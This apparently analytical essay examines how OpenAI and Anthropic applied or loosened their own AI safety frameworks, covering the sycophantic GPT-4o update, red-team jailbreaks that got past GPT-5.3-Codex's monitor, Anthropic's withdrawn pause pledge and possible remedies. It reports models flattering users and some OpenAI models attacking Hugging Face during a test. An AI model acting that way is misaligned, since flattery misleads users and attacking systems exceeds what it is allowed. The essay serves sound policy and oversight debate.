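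OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update. The automated test results generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares their reactions with other users'. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because it gave the automated and A/B results more weight than the testers' unease.

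OpenAI wrote a week later that its decision "was the wrong call." By the Sunday after the launch, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

At the time, OpenAI's rules gave little guidance to the people deciding whether to launch. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress. No rule determined how much weight to give an experienced tester's doubts.

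The favourable numbers were also not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also measured these ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of approval it had trained the model to win. The testers' unease did not come from user ratings, which was a good reason to take it seriously.

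OpenAI could have delayed this update for a week and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. The delay would have done little harm, because the existing version worked. This is easier to see in hindsight, however. Experienced testers probably often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that shelved every such update would release very few.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional test phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra seventeen months later is consistent with the new policy on blocking launches.

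GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to classify. In 1,375 hours of work, red teams found six universal jailbreaks that got past its monitor on all the test requests and 14 that did so on most. In a separate exercise, testers confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor missed something it should have stopped. OpenAI judged the jailbreaks "not blocking" and said it would fix them. It reasoned that the monitor was only one layer of protection, that anyone who got past it could still lose their account, and that the red teams' results showed how much effort an attack took.

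Each complete jailbreak took about 229 hours on average. But OpenAI noted that the more skilled groups were faster, and the AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak worked on 77.8% of the forbidden requests in the institute's test. The 10-hour figure seems more relevant than the average, because one skilled attacker can publish a jailbreak for everyone else to copy.

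OpenAI may have been right that the other layers were enough. But unless it decided beforehand how quick or reliable a jailbreak had to be to stop the launch, "not blocking" could mean either that the safeguards met the standard or that the company excused a failure.

### Lowering the standard

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements for that kind of danger, but only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It must also share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

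OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes in the industry. The reasoning is that if criminals can already get the same help from a poorly protected model, strong safeguards on another model prevent less harm but still hinder legitimate users.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards take 500 hours to defeat and a competitor's take 20. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they took only 30 hours and still meet the requirement to remain more protective than the competitor. The limit on overall risk would then be almost the only constraint, and OpenAI decides for itself whether an increase in risk is meaningful. Attackers might also prefer OpenAI's model because it is better at the task. If the competitor later repaired its safeguards, OpenAI's lower standard could become the main source of risk.

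Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because it would let critics test OpenAI's reasoning. But under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is already supposed to consider the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and it doesn't have to announce that it did. The group could accept weaker protection as "sufficient" because of that risk, without OpenAI invoking the clause.

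In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if a model became dangerous enough to need certain safeguards and the company didn't have them. The pledge had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy until version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

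Gallagher reports two of Anthropic's reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

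Karnofsky raises a serious problem. If a test result could force a company to stop work while its rivals carry on, everyone involved has a motive to doubt the result. But that is as much a reason to change who judges the result as to change what follows from it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The company's history also suggests that the severity of the consequences matters. With Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter protections without being sure the model needed them, perhaps because they were manageable and a pause might not have been.

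Kaplan's reason is harder to answer. A company that stops alone may lose its customers and influence without making the world much safer. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that a leading company can stop some of its work for a while, but not that it could sustain a year-long pause. Yet a pledge that lapses when competitors are close lapses just when companies are tempted to cut corners. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in 2024, writing that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

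Anthropic at least changed the rule publicly, which is more honest than keeping a pledge and reinterpreting it to avoid its requirements when a model fails. The public change also gave critics something definite to object to. But it left regulators with little to enforce, because a law that requires companies to keep their published promises can't do much about a promise a company has withdrawn.

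### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

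The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The framework requires them before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level in cybersecurity, with no other condition. But the framework's description of the risk, printed beside the requirement, refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction.

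OpenAI argued that this phrase makes the safeguards necessary only for models with both abilities. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous and clarified it in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The critics' reading fits the text better. The framework elsewhere lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in any model at the High level, so the cybersecurity requirement would add very little if it applied only to models with that autonomy. OpenAI's interpretation does explain why the safeguards are there, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to escape its controls.

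Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know how autonomous the model was. It admitted that it had no robust test of autonomy and relied on substitutes, including the TerminalBench benchmark, along with the judgement of its own experts and the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it didn't take the same precaution with autonomy.

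OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model and thought the results suggested that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. But it checked the model's work only afterwards, and it acknowledged that this could not prevent harm well enough to count as adequate protection in a formal report on the risks of internal use. If the requirement applied, OpenAI seems not to have met it.

The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the model has become public, so the allegation remains unproven. Five months after the release, other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The risk behind the disputed requirement was clearly not distant, though the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

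OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by amending the framework before relying on the narrower meaning. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that California's law would have allowed this. Because OpenAI clarified the rule in the same document that announced the model, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was explaining what it had always meant or changing the rule to suit the release.

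### Which remedies fit which failures

Four remedies come up often in debates about these failures: deadlines for publishing test results, protection for whistleblowers, approval by an outsider, and a written record of dissent.

| What gave way | Most useful remedy | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The step: Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview | A publication deadline tied to first outside access | Google would have had to publish its card in March |
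| The evidence: shorter tests at OpenAI | Whistleblower protection | Testers could have reported the problem to an authority as well as to the press |
| The evidence: an unchecked repair to GPT-5.5 | Outside approval | The institute would have tested the final safeguards before the launch |
| The result: the GPT-4o update | Recorded dissent | Someone would have had to answer the testers in writing |
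| The standard: Anthropic's pledge to pause | A common rule for all developers | Anthropic would have had less reason to fear losing ground |
| The requirement: GPT-5.3-Codex | Outside approval | Someone other than OpenAI would have decided what the rule meant |

Publication deadlines take little effort to set, and it is easy to tell whether a company has met one. They work best against secrecy or delay, but help much less when a company is willing to publish bad news and launch anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. A deadline some weeks before the launch would help more than one on the day, because outsiders could object while the company could still change its mind.

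Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would never put in a system card. The public learned about the shorter tests from people who told a newspaper. A complaint made inside the company may end up with the managers who made the decision. Employees also have to know the rules to report a breach. One former OpenAI employee said that information about safety procedures was so closely held that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it. Whistleblowing also does little when a company openly lowers a standard, because there is no breach to report.

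Outside approval is the strongest of the four remedies but the hardest to carry out, because assessors with enough skill, time and access are scarce. It could start with narrow questions that cause little delay, such as whether a fix stops the jailbreak that prompted it, or which of two readings of a requirement applies. Gallagher observes that no independent body can currently settle such a dispute before a model is released.

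Gallagher also warns that an audit achieves little if the standard behind it has little substance. Financial auditors check companies against rules that others write. In the United States, a specialist nonprofit writes them, and a federal regulator oversees it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued against prescribing standards in law so soon, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which ones are best. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details and prefers a system in which the government sets the goals and licensed private bodies work out how to meet them. That seems a reasonable answer to Ball, though the system would take years to build, and the private bodies would need protection from the companies they oversee.

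Recording dissent takes almost no effort. OpenAI already promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. It could also record who disagreed, what would have changed their minds, and how the person who approved the release answered them. Testers should write down their views before they see the A/B results, so that good results don't lead them to drop a vague but accurate worry. This record would give the board something specific to review and make it harder to claim later that nobody had noticed a problem, though it wouldn't stop a determined executive. It will lose much of its value if testers start objecting to everything to protect themselves.

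Lowered standards are the hardest failure to remedy, because a company needs to be able to correct a bad rule. A partial remedy would be to apply a weaker standard only to models whose testing begins after the company announces the change. OpenAI and Anthropic could still lower their standards in response to competitors, but not to pass a model that had just failed. Only a rule that also binds competitors would relieve the competitive pressure.
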